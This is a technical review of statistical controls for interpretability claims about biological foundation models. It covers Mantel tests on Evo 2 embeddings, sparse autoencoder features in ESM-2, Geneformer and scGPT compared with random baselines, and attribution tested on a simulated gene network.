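A Mantel test accounts for each species appearing in many pairwise distances. The researcher correlates the tables of embedding distances and tree distances, then shuffles the species names in one table, moving each row together with its column, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating the shuffle many times gives the null distribution. Each shuffled table still contains the distances among the same set of points, so the null preserves the dependence between distances that share a species.

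A test that treats pairs as independent can give a much smaller p-value than a Mantel test. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compares distances between languages inside a translation model with differences in how their words sound. For 321 pairs of related languages, a test that treated the pairs as independent gave p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. A Mantel test that shuffled languages only within their subfamilies gave p = 0.0001, the lowest value possible with its 9,999 permutations. Shuffling bacteria only within their classes would test whether Evo 2's embeddings follow the finer branches of the tree or only separate the large groups.

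A Mantel test can't rule out sequence composition as the explanation for Goodfire's correlations. It treats all species as interchangeable under the null, so GC content, or any other trait that drifts along the tree, would usually give a significant result too. Chance is already an unlikely explanation for the correlations, so a very small p-value would add little.

*Phylogenetic signal in marine mammal and bird vocalizations* (Rincón Yepes, 2026) has a more useful design, which compares distances between 32 marine mammals in the embeddings of audio models with the mammals' evolutionary distances. The correlation was 0.41 for one model, CLAP, and 0.04 for a set of standard sound features. CLAP's correlation was still 0.404 in a partial Mantel test, which holds a third set of distances constant, in this case differences in the main frequency of the calls. The same test on Evo 2 would use DNA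 word frequencies as both the baseline and the control.

He also estimated the uncertainty by resampling species instead of pairs. CLAP's 95% interval was 0.26 to 0.65, but treating the 496 pairs as independent would give roughly 0.33 to 0.48. The resampled interval may be somewhat too high, because drawing the same species twice can create pairs with zero distance in both tables.

The same reasoning applies to Goodfire's clade hold-out. Twenty held-out clades with 24 species each give 114,960 species pairs, about 95% of which join two different clades. If Goodfire scored these pairs, the 0.9 mostly reflects how well the map placed about 20 clades relative to one another, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of pairs.

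### A replication with much weaker correlations

Green and Yukich (2026), in *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2*, repeated Goodfire's analysis with 2,458 species. They did the work in four and a half days on one GPU, as a project for the training programme ARENA. They found the same trends, but much weaker ones:

| Correlation with tree distance | Goodfire | Green and Yukich |
|---|---|---|
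| Cosine distance between embeddings (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Path distance through the graph | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Learned subspace, training species | 0.98 | 0.504 |

Green and Yukich think the choice of species is the most likely cause of their lower correlation. They took their species from three files of Evo 2's training data, which may cover the tree unevenly. An uneven sample can lower a correlation by narrowing the range of tree distances. But if the relation were otherwise the same, the spread of distances would have to be about a third of Goodfire's to reduce the correlation from 0.78 to 0.379.

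They also suspect the neighbour graph, because *k* = 27 may connect sparse regions badly. Goodfire chose 27 to suit its own species, so a different sample might well need another value. But the correlation fell most for cosine distance, which doesn't use the graph, so the main problem must lie in the choice of species or in the embeddings.

Their description of the embeddings contains a possible cause that they don't discuss. They report five samples per genome "at 5% coverage", but five windows of 4,000 letters cover only 0.5% of a genome of 4 million letters, and covering 5% would take 50 windows. Five windows would be enough only for a genome of 400,000 letters, far smaller than a typical bacterium's.

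If they used five windows, their averages would be much noisier than Goodfire's. The second halves would contain 10,000 letters, and a typical four-letter word would appear about 39 times, so its frequency would be uncertain by about 16% instead of 5%. Differences between regions of the same genome would add to this noise. The phrase may be a mistake in the write-up, which appeared about five months after the work. Their code is public, so someone could check how many windows they used, then rerun a few hundred species with 50 windows each.

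They also attribute the gap to comparing different kinds of score, because they misread Goodfire's 0.98 as a clade hold-out score. It is a score on training species, like their own 0.504, so the gap is real. Goodfire's hold-out score is about 0.9. The gap may still be partly due to poor optimisation. Their map had more dimensions than there were species, so a much better fit than 0.504 should have existed. They report that training converged, but it may have stopped far from the best solution.

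The table also weakens the case for a curved surface, because path distance did no better than cosine distance in Goodfire's data (0.78 against 0.80). The two figures are different kinds of correlation, so a fair test would use the same kind for both, or compare path distance with a simple curve fitted to cosine distance.

### Whether Evo 2 uses what a researcher can read

In an online discussion, critics and a defender of Goodfire's finding disagreed about whether readable distances show that Evo 2 uses a representation of ancestry. One critic imagined that evolution consisted only of single-letter changes. Evolutionary distance could then be read from a vector that lists a genome's letters, even though the vector would involve no understanding of evolution. The critic argued that using random windows rules out this construction but not slightly more sophisticated ones. Another participant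 gave word frequencies and GC content as examples, and proposed building a tree from the embeddings and comparing its branching with that of the real tree.

The critic also compared the network to a video game. A classifier might be able to predict from the computer's memory whether the player is tired, because tired people play differently, but the game never computes tiredness.

The defender, who had cited Goodfire's result as the inspiration for a similar search in scGPT, replied that the important discovery was a compact structure that interpretability tools can detect. On this view, the structure's compactness is some evidence that the model uses it, and researchers can learn something from it about how networks organise features, whatever the features mean.

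The critic accepted that a readable tree is evidence that Evo 2 uses ancestry, but considered it weak because the tree would probably be readable even if the model didn't. If a readable tree is certain when Evo 2 uses ancestry and 90% likely when it doesn't, someone who began at 50% should move only to about 53%. The critic's argument about compactness is less convincing. It relies on a theorem that random projections to fewer dimensions roughly preserve distances, but with only ten dimensions a typical distance would be off by about 22%. But Goodfire fitted its subspace to the tree, so the subspace's small size isn't strong evidence for the defender either.

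Composition is useful to Evo 2 because a network that represents a genome's codon preferences can predict the next letter better. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 infers the species from the preceding DNA to improve its predictions. But if the preferences alone are enough, the tree could appear in the embeddings as a by-product, because related species have similar preferences.

The defender had also written that nobody told Evo 2 about evolution, which isn't quite right. Green and Yukich note that the data for a later stage of its training include tags, every 131,000 letters, that give each bacterium's full classification from domain to species. Evo 2 didn't have to predict these tags, but it could read them as context and learn which DNA goes with which group. Comparing versions of Evo 2 from before and after that stage would show whether the tags helped create the tree.

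A protein model can encode evolutionary distance without making good use of it. MSA Pairformer weights each protein in a set of related proteins to predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* (2026) reports that these weights tracked evolutionary distance, and that in one layer they accounted for more than 60% of its variance in some cases. Yet giving every protein the same weight often produced better predictions. The corresponding test for Evo 2 is to remove the ten-dimensional subspace at layer 24 and measure how much worse the network predicts DNA than when ten other directions with equal variance are removed. Repeating this with only the part of the subspace that word frequencies can't predict would show whether Evo 2 uses anything about ancestry beyond composition.

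## Sparse features in protein and cell models, compared with random ones

Goodfire looked for one known structure in Evo 2, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a structure in advance. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then search a database for what each feature might represent. They report thousands of features in ESM-2, Geneformer and scGPT that match known biology. But the larger the dictionary, the more features can match by chance, so these counts mean little without a comparison with random features.

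### How researchers train and label a dictionary

SAEs assume superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than its embedding has dimensions. Each concept would have its own direction, with only a few concepts active at a time. A single dimension, or neuron, would then respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the embedding *x* by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero. This gives an activation fᵢ(x) for every feature *i*. The decoder multiplies each feature's dictionary vector dᵢ by its activation and adds them up:

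x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction more accurate, and the penalty on the activations keeps most of them at zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations.

This training uses no biological labels, so the features have to be labeled afterwards. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features each on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, which has 8 million weights and represents each amino acid as a vector of 320 numbers. They compared the features with 433 concepts, such as binding sites, zinc fingers and larger domains, from the curated protein database Swiss-Prot.

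A feature counts as "on" at an amino acid if its activation exceeds a threshold, which Simon and Zou chose from five options for each pair of feature and concept. The match score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of amino acids with the feature on that also carry the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated domains in which the feature is on for at least one amino acid.

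Simon and Zou calculate recall by domain because many features mark only part of a domain. For example, one feature is active at two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 by amino acid and 1.0 by domain. Calculating recall by domain is reasonable, but it makes matches easier. When recall is 1, F1 exceeds 0.5 if precision exceeds one third, so a feature can match a concept even if almost two thirds of the amino acids it marks lie outside that concept.

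### 46 neurons and 2,548 features

In the 2024 preprint (*Nature Methods* published the study in October 2025), up to 2,548 features per layer had an F1 above 0.5 for at least one concept, covering 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer, covering 15. Simon and Zou take this as strong evidence of superposition.

Much of the difference comes from the size of the dictionary, which has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. A concept matched 25% of features and 14% of neurons, so a feature is about 1.7 times as likely to match as a neuron, although the raw counts differ by a factor of 55. The rise from 15 to 143 concepts is better evidence, but 10,240 features also have more chances to match any given concept. Simon and Zou also put the neurons at a disadvantage by counting only high values as "on", so a neuron that signals a concept with a low value could not match.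 It would be fairer to compare the features with 10,240 random directions through the same embeddings.

Two results don't depend on these counts. One feature marks the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active in a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no such motif, but InterPro, a separate database, does. The feature therefore predicted the motif correctly, though a single selected example can't show how often such predictions succeed.

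Simon and Zou also found features that activate at every third amino acid in collagen-like proteins, where glycine repeats at that interval. When they increased the activation of these features at one glycine, ESM-2 gave a higher probability of glycine three positions later. Increasing features that respond to any glycine had no such effect on distant positions. They tested only a few short sequences, but the result indicates that ESM-2 uses the periodic features.

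### Four million possible matches

Pairing 10,240 features with 433 concepts gives 4.4 million pairs. If each pair had a one-in-10,000 chance of a good score by luck, about 440 pairs would get one.

Choosing the best feature for each concept raises the scores too. Suppose every activation is a random number and a researcher correlates each feature with a yes-or-no label on 100 proteins. A typical correlation would be about 0.1 in either direction, but the best of 10,240 features would be about 0.37. The researcher can correct for this by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search, as with the search for the best pair of layers in scGPT and Geneformer.

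Simon and Zou guard against chance matches by requiring an F1 above 0.5 in each half of a set of 50,000 proteins. If the halves were independent, a one-in-10,000 chance of a lucky match in one half would become one in 100 million for both, and the expected number of lucky pairs would fall to 0.04. But they split the proteins at random, so close relatives can end up in both halves. A concept could enter the test with as few as 11 domains in one half. If all of them belong to one protein family, a feature that happens to respond to that family will probably pass in both halves.

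Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, reduced this problem by grouping similar proteins and taking at most one from each group. They trained their own SAEs on the same version of ESM-2. For each feature, they used a classifier to predict the positions where the feature is on from the shape of the nearby protein backbone and some information about the amino acids. As a null model, they shuffled the "on" labels among the positions of each protein 100 times.

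After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 84% to 94% of the features in three layers were significantly associated with this local geometry, but most of the associations were weak. Setlur and colleagues measured strength by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.01, because a typical feature is active at only 1% of positions. Depending on the layer, 82% to 95% of the geometrically annotated features scored below 0.3, and at most 6% scored above 0.6.

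Their null model may also be too easy to beat. If a feature is on for a run of neighbouring amino acids, the shuffle breaks up the run, while the backbone's shape still varies smoothly along the chain. Two smooth patterns line up by chance far more easily than a smooth pattern and a scattered one. Sliding all the labels along the protein by the same random distance would keep the runs intact. Separately, the number of shuffles limits the smallest possible p-value to 1/101, so with 10,240 features the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure must accept either none of them or at least 2,028.

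### Amino acids survive the shuffled weights

To test whether the matches depend on training, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new SAEs on the scrambled network and repeated the matching. No feature matched any Swiss-Prot concept with an F1 above 0.5, but hundreds still matched single amino acid types.

An SAE can recover amino acid types even from a scrambled network, because each type enters with its own fixed vector, which later layers partly preserve. Recognising a binding site requires combining information from the surrounding sequence, which random weights don't do usefully. Simon and Zou tried 20 training settings per layer for the real network and only six for the scrambled one, but that is unlikely to explain a difference between thousands of matches and none.

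The control shows that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned, but this could be only common sequence patterns, since a short motif can be enough to recognise a zinc finger. Setlur and colleagues found that 69% to 78% of features were significantly associated with motifs from MEME, a standard tool that finds recurring sequence patterns. A useful next comparison would be to match such motifs directly with the Swiss-Prot concepts and count how many of the 143 they cover.

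Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly the features would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.72. They don't report this correlation for the scrambled network, but research on language models suggests that it could be high.

### Language models with random weights

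Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each model with copies whose weights were random, with the same mean and variance as the originals. Another language model described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to identify the words on which each feature was active.

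In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell close to chance. A network therefore doesn't need training to produce features that are easy to describe, as long as each word keeps a consistent vector.

Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. A feature that responds to a single word scores well because it is easy to describe. The amino-acid features in the scrambled ESM-2 are the protein equivalent of these single-word features. Swiss-Prot concepts are a harder test because most depend on context.

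Model size may also matter. Among the Pythia models, random networks scored worse relative to trained ones at smaller sizes, and InterPLM's control used an ESM-2 with only 8 million weights. A scrambled ESM-2 with billions of weights might match some concepts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that, in a BERT model with entirely random weights, some principal components of the embeddings correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05. The paper deliberately omitted a correction for multiple tests, which would probably remove these correlations.

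In a harder case from the same paper, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a Pythia model. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. With random weights in the layers, this fell to about 38% at the last layer, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. Guessing would again have been the wrong comparison, because the input vectors already carry much of the information. The equivalent test for Geneformer would keep its learned input vector for each gene and randomise only the layers, to show which features come from processing a cell and which come from the fixed gene vectors.

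### Random dictionaries for a trained model

A researcher can also keep the model unchanged and randomise the SAE's dictionary, to test whether a trained SAE finds better features than random directions in the same embeddings.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with Google's language model Gemma 2. In a "frozen decoder" SAE, the dictionary vectors are random and stay fixed while the encoder learns. A "frozen encoder" SAE instead fixes the random weights that determine what activates each feature. In a "soft-frozen decoder" SAE, the dictionary vectors can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

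Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's factual answers. But no single baseline achieved all of these scores. For one type of SAE at one layer, the detailed results were:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing facts |
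|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The high scores for descriptions and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is a poor stand-in for a random dictionary because it can still learn a great deal. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

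The frozen decoder is a stricter test, and it did much worse at editing facts. Across all the layers and models, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for predicting concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" is too strong a word. The fixed random vectors' score of 0.69 is still striking, because it keeps 86% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing, which scores 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues explain that some of the tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. The same could happen in InterPLM's matching, which also searches a large dictionary for the features that best fit a concept.

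*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3. When a classifier could use 50 features, an untrained dictionary matched a trained SAE at three of four sites. With only one or two features, the trained SAE was clearly better at identifying languages.

None of this implies that the language models learned nothing. A random dictionary still reads a trained model's embeddings, so it can pick up whatever the model learned. The two kinds of randomisation test different claims:

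| What the researcher randomises | What a better score than the baseline shows | Closest test on a protein or cell model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The features depend on what the model learned | InterPLM's scrambled ESM-2 |
| The dictionary | SAE training found better features than arbitrary directions | InterPLM's single neurons, with a much smaller set |

Kedzierska and colleagues used untrained networks to test whole embeddings from the cell model scGPT, and Wu did the same for the DNA model GenomeOcean. Training SAEs on the same untrained networks would extend the comparison to individual features.

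### 107,000 features in Geneformer and scGPT

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE with *k* = 32 on each layer of both cell models, which gave 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they were over-represented in any category from five databases, including Gene Ontology, STRING and TRRUST. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer's features and 29% to 34% of scGPT's had at least one significant category.

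Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions. But that number comes mostly from the dictionary size he chose. Eighteen layers with 4,608 features each give 82,944 features, and removing the 419 that were never active in the test data leaves 82,525. One concept could appear in all eighteen dictionaries and be counted each time, and nearly half the features have no label.

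He also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are "invisible" to singular value decomposition, meaning they have a cosine of 0.7 or less with each of the 50 main axes. A random vector in 1,152 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.03 with any axis, so practically every feature in a random dictionary would be invisible too. He describes the near-right angles between dictionary vectors as excellent, but random vectors would be even closer to right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.024, compared with 0.033 to 0.040 in his dictionaries.

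The labels also need a baseline, because coexpressed genes can produce significant labels even for a random pattern, as Fulcher and colleagues showed with brain maps. Kendiukhov reports no control with random weights or a random dictionary, so it is unclear how far the 59% exceeds what arbitrary directions would give.

A causal test has a related weakness. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and compared the change in output for genes with the feature's annotation to the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36. But the annotation comes from the genes on which the feature is most active, and switching a feature off has a direct effect only where it is active, so a random feature labelled in the same way should also affect its annotated genes more than others. The highest ratio, 114.5, is large mainly because the change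 in the other genes was only 0.002. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which indicates no specificity. Kendiukhov attributes this to the placeholder expression values he had to use as input.

### Three of 48 transcription factors

Attention had not improved predictions of knockdown effects, so Kendiukhov tested whether SAE features reflect regulation better. He used K562 cells in which CRISPRi had repressed one of 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors listed in TRRUST. For 92 of the 100 genes, at least one feature in layer 11 of Geneformer changed clearly. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors had a changed feature whose top genes included significantly more of the factor's recorded targets than expected.

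The SAEs' training data might have been too narrow, since it included only K562 cells. So he trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells. At the best of four layers, 5 of 48 factors now passed. He concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the SAEs.

Even these few successes may be due to chance. If each factor had a 5% probability of passing by luck, three or more of 48 would pass 43% of the time. Across the four layers of the second experiment, 10 of 192 tests were positive, and the same 5% rate would produce 9.6 on average. The successful factors also differed completely between the two SAEs at the same layer. MAX, PHB2 and SRF passed with the original SAE, and ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB passed with the new one.

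The other factors' failure is hard to interpret, though, because the test may be too weak to detect a real regulatory signal. Each knockdown changed only 2.5 features on average. With 20 top genes per feature, that covers about 50 genes, so a factor's targets could respond without being among them. Kendiukhov also used only 20 cells per knockdown, and the targets recorded in TRRUST may not respond in K562 cells.

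An easy positive control would be to test the genes whose measured expression changed most after each knockdown against TRRUST in the same way. If those genes also matched the recorded targets for only a few factors, the problem would lie in the benchmark. Until someone runs this control, the result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence that Geneformer lacks regulatory knowledge.

### Other seeds, other dictionaries

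An SAE starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same embeddings can produce different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of SAEs and cite Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

Variation between training seeds matters most for claims about individual features. The share of features with a label might hardly change from one seed to the next, even if a feature for mitochondrial organisation, for example, appears with only one of them. A researcher can train several SAEs with different seeds and keep only the features that have a close counterpart in each. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 is strict enough to rule out chance counterparts, because in ESM-2's 320 dimensions the best match for a random vector among 10,240 others would have a cosine of only about 0.21.

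Differences between SAE training seeds could also affect how we interpret one of Kendiukhov's findings. Only 2% to 3% of Geneformer's features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 in the next layer, and he concludes that the model rebuilds its features at every layer. But he trained a separate SAE for each layer and doesn't report how many features two SAEs share when trained on the same layer with different seeds. If they also shared few, the low figure would partly reflect the training of the SAEs.

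Features in distant layers tend to be active together. Kendiukhov found that between 97% and 99.8% of features were active together with at least one feature in a later layer more than eight times as often as expected. He calls these links "information highways". But each position in the input corresponds to the same gene at every layer, so two features that respond to that gene will be active together regardless of what the layers between them compute. This result therefore also needs a random-dictionary baseline.

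### Knockoffs

Features in a dictionary are often correlated, so it is hard to tell which are related to a concept and which are only correlated with a feature that is. Statisticians developed knockoffs for this problem. For each real feature, the researcher generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without using the concept's labels. A classifier then predicts the concept from the real and fake features together.

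For feature *j*, the score Wⱼ is the size of the real feature's weight in the classifier minus the size of the fake one's. If the real feature adds nothing to the prediction, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below *q*, the researcher uses the smallest threshold *t* for which

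(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose 60 real features beat their fakes by at least *t*, and two fakes beat the real features by as much. The ratio is (1 + 2)/60 = 0.05, so the researcher can accept the 60 features at the 5% level.

The method uses no p-values, so the number of shuffles no longer sets a limit. But because of the added 1, at *q* = 0.05 it accepts either at least 20 features or none, which is a problem for a concept with only three or four genuine features. If several features are near copies of one another, the classifier also splits its weight among them, and each may not score higher than its fake.

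Realistic knockoffs are hard to make for SAE features, which are zero almost everywhere. The proteins must also be independent, so a researcher would need to use one protein per family, as Setlur and colleagues do. Knockoffs can't replace a random-weight control. The amino-acid features in the scrambled ESM-2 would easily pass a knockoff test, because they do predict amino acids even though the network has learned nothing.

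## Attribution tested on a simulated gene network

*Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024) used knockoffs to infer regulatory edges from expression data, then checked the edges against experimental records, such as where transcription factors bind DNA. More of the edges were wrong than the method had estimated. The paper attributes the excess to unmeasured confounding, in which something outside the data affects the expression of two genes at once. That explanation is hard to confirm in real cells because nobody has a complete list of which genes regulate which.

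In a simulation, the true gene network is known. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026), trained scGPT from scratch on simulated cells. They then tested whether attribution, which traces a model's prediction back to its inputs, recovers the network that generated the cells.

### Why real cells offer no complete ground truth

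Biologists look for a transcription factor's direct targets mainly by mapping where it binds DNA, or by changing its activity and measuring which genes respond. *Dual threshold optimization and network inference reveal convergent evidence* compared the two methods in yeast, which has the most complete data. The median factor bound 17 genes, and deleting a factor changed the expression of 318, but only 3 genes were on both lists. Most responding genes must therefore be indirect targets. In human K562 cells, the median factor affected fewer than 0.5% of the genes it bound.

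When a transcription factor is deleted, a gene it binds may change expression by coincidence. Deleting the yeast factor Gln3 changed 53% of the genes it binds, but also 43% of all genes. About four fifths of the overlap between bound and changed genes would therefore exist even if binding had no effect on expression.

*Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) describes the same problem with a reference network for K562 cells, which records physical binding and has gaps. According to *PerturbPFN* (2026), the benchmark geneRNIB combines several partial measures because no complete human network exists.

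### A network of 128 genes

In the simulation, the expression levels *x* of 128 genes change over time according to

dx = (Ax + b + γ) dt + σ dw

The matrix A is the regulatory network, and its entry A_ji is how strongly gene *i* raises or lowers gene *j*. The vector b sets a baseline, γ is the perturbation, and the last term adds random fluctuations. Each gene has 10 regulators, chosen at random, with random signs and strengths between 1 and 3. A second cellular context has the same genes but a different baseline, and half of each gene's incoming edges are rewired. A final step turns the levels into noisy counts like those from sequencing.

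Rezaei Jafari and colleagues pretrained scGPT on 8 million unperturbed cells, with the usual task of predicting masked expression values. They then attached STATE, a module that predicts how a population of cells responds to a perturbation, and trained the combined model on another 5 million unperturbed cells and 1 million perturbed ones. The perturbations covered all 128 genes, one at a time.

Because A is known, the direct and total effects of each perturbation can be calculated exactly:

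direct = Aγ, total = −A⁻¹γ

The direct effect is the perturbed gene's immediate influence on the genes it regulates. The total effect is the change in average expression once the system has settled, including influence passed on through other genes. In *Latent Causal Diffusions for Single-Cell Perturbation Modeling*, Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that differential expression, the measured change after a perturbation, corresponds to the total effect.

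Take five invented genes in a ring, where each activates the next with strength 0.5 and decays at rate 1. A push of 1 on gene 1 eventually raises the five genes by these amounts:

| Gene | Direct target of gene 1? | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (perturbed) | 1.03 |
| 2 | yes | 0.52 |
| 3 | no | 0.26 |
| 4 | no | 0.13 |
| 5 | no | 0.06 |

All five genes respond, although gene 1 regulates only gene 2. If gene 1 also repressed gene 3 with strength 0.25, its direct and indirect effects on gene 3 would cancel, and gene 3 would show no response despite being a direct target.

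### Tracing a prediction back to its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with one output, here the predicted expression of one gene, and divides it among the neurons that produced it. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's own inputs, and so on back to the data. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed the method for image classifiers. In their basic formula, neuron *i* receives a part of neuron *k*'s relevance R_k in proportion to its contribution:

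R_i←k = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the neuron's activation and w_ik is the weight of its connection to *k*. Suppose neuron *k* has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contribute 4 and −1, which add up to 3. The inputs receive relevances of 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1)/3 = −2. The total is still 6, and the negative value marks an input that worked against the prediction.

Many ways of dividing the relevance keep the total constant, as Bach and colleagues point out, so the result could depend on the chosen rule. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the rule for attention in STATE, the ranking of genes barely changed (a correlation of 0.999). They also found that masking the most relevant input genes first shifted the predictions more than masking the least relevant first, so the scores reflect what the model uses.

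Each pair of perturbed gene and output gene received two scores. Perturbation relevance measures how much the input that identifies the perturbed gene contributes to the prediction. Gene relevance measures how much that gene's own expression in an unperturbed cell contributes. Both scores cover the whole path from input to prediction, whereas an attention weight covers one step.

### Modest recovery with the whole network known

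For each perturbation, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ranked the other 127 genes by score and calculated the average precision, which is high when the direct targets are near the top. A random ranking would give about 0.08, because a gene has about 10 direct targets among the 127. They also compared the signs of the scores with the signs of the direct effects, and correlated the scores with the total effects.

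The null test compared the same scores with 999 degree-preserving rewirings of the true network, which keep each gene's incoming and outgoing edge counts. Gene relevance recovered direct edges modestly but significantly (p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 rewirings), but it did not recover the signs or the total effects.

Perturbation relevance did about as well on all three measures as the model's predicted change in expression. This doesn't show that the model learned how the genes regulate each other, because the test cells came from perturbations it had seen in training. It could have learned just one typical response for each of the 128 perturbations in each context. The measured change in expression matched the network much better than any score from the model. The model's predictions were also mediocre, with an error of 0.855 across all genes, compared with 0.606 for a baseline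 that predicts the same average profile for every perturbation.

Gene relevance is the more interesting result because it depends on relations between genes in unperturbed cells, but two things weaken it. The researchers also tested this dependence more directly, by masking the perturbed gene in the input and recording how the predictions changed, and the results stayed close to those for the rewired networks. They also didn't compare gene relevance with the plain correlation between two genes in the unperturbed cells. That correlation did as well as attention in K562 cells, and it could well explain the modest recovery of edges here.

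Rezaei Jafari and colleagues developed their analysis on the first context and looked at the second only after fixing the protocol. They therefore didn't tune the analysis to the second context, whereas the AI loop in the 141-hypothesis screen could tune its analysis to the supposedly held-out lung cells. The results were similar in both contexts, but the model had trained on both, so this doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar network. *Mechanisms Matter*, which developed the kind of simulator used here, found that no model it tested generalised to a context with different causal mechanisms.

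### With six annotated genes, the null models disagree

Researchers who work with real cells never know the whole network. To imitate this, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the six genes that responded most strongly to each perturbation and revealed only which of them were direct targets. They scored each method by recall@20, the share of these revealed targets that appeared among its 20 highest-ranked genes.

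Recall rose during training. After 5 of 20 epochs (passes through the training data), both relevance scores were already above those of untrained models, but the predicted change in expression was not. The untrained models came in two versions, one entirely random and one with a pretrained scGPT and an untrained STATE. Each version had only five copies, so a rank-based p-value against either could not be lower than 1/6. The researchers kept scGPT's weights fixed for the first five epochs, so any improvement in that period came from STATE.

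For the fully trained model, they used three null models:

| Null model | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random genes as targets (100 copies) | Whether the scores favour the annotated genes over arbitrary ones | All scores clearly beat it |
| Permuted perturbations (100 copies) | Whether the scores are specific to the perturbed gene | All scores clearly beat it |
| Rewired networks | Whether the scores favour direct targets over other strong responders | No score significantly beats it |

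The third control suggests that the scores simply pick out genes that respond strongly, whether or not the perturbed gene regulates them directly. With only the first two controls, researchers could have reported that attribution discovers gene regulation.

### How a method that knows nothing about edges passes two controls

In the ring of five genes, for example, an analyst annotates the two strongest responders to each perturbation. When gene 1 is perturbed, these are genes 2 and 3, and the analyst records that only gene 2 is a direct target. A method that lists the two strongest responders in any order always includes the direct target, so its recall@2 is 1.00 over all five perturbations.

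The random-target control replaces each recorded target with a random gene from the other four. The method's list contains two of those four, so it includes the random target half the time. The probability that it does so for all five perturbations is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, which gives p = 0.03.

**Permuted perturbations.** This test reassigns the five lists among the five perturbations. Of the 120 possible assignments, only two give a recall of 1.00. One is the original. The other shifts every list one place around the ring, so that gene 2 receives gene 1's list, which still includes gene 3. The p-value is 2/120, or 0.017.

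Each rewired network keeps one outgoing and one incoming edge per gene, as in the ring. Without self-links, 44 networks have this property, including the real one. The analyst still annotates the two strongest responders, and the rewired network determines which of them counts as a direct target. In 2 of the 44 networks, no annotated gene is a target, so there is nothing to score. In the other 42, the method lists both of the strongest responders, which include every recorded target, so its recall is always 1.00 and p = 1.

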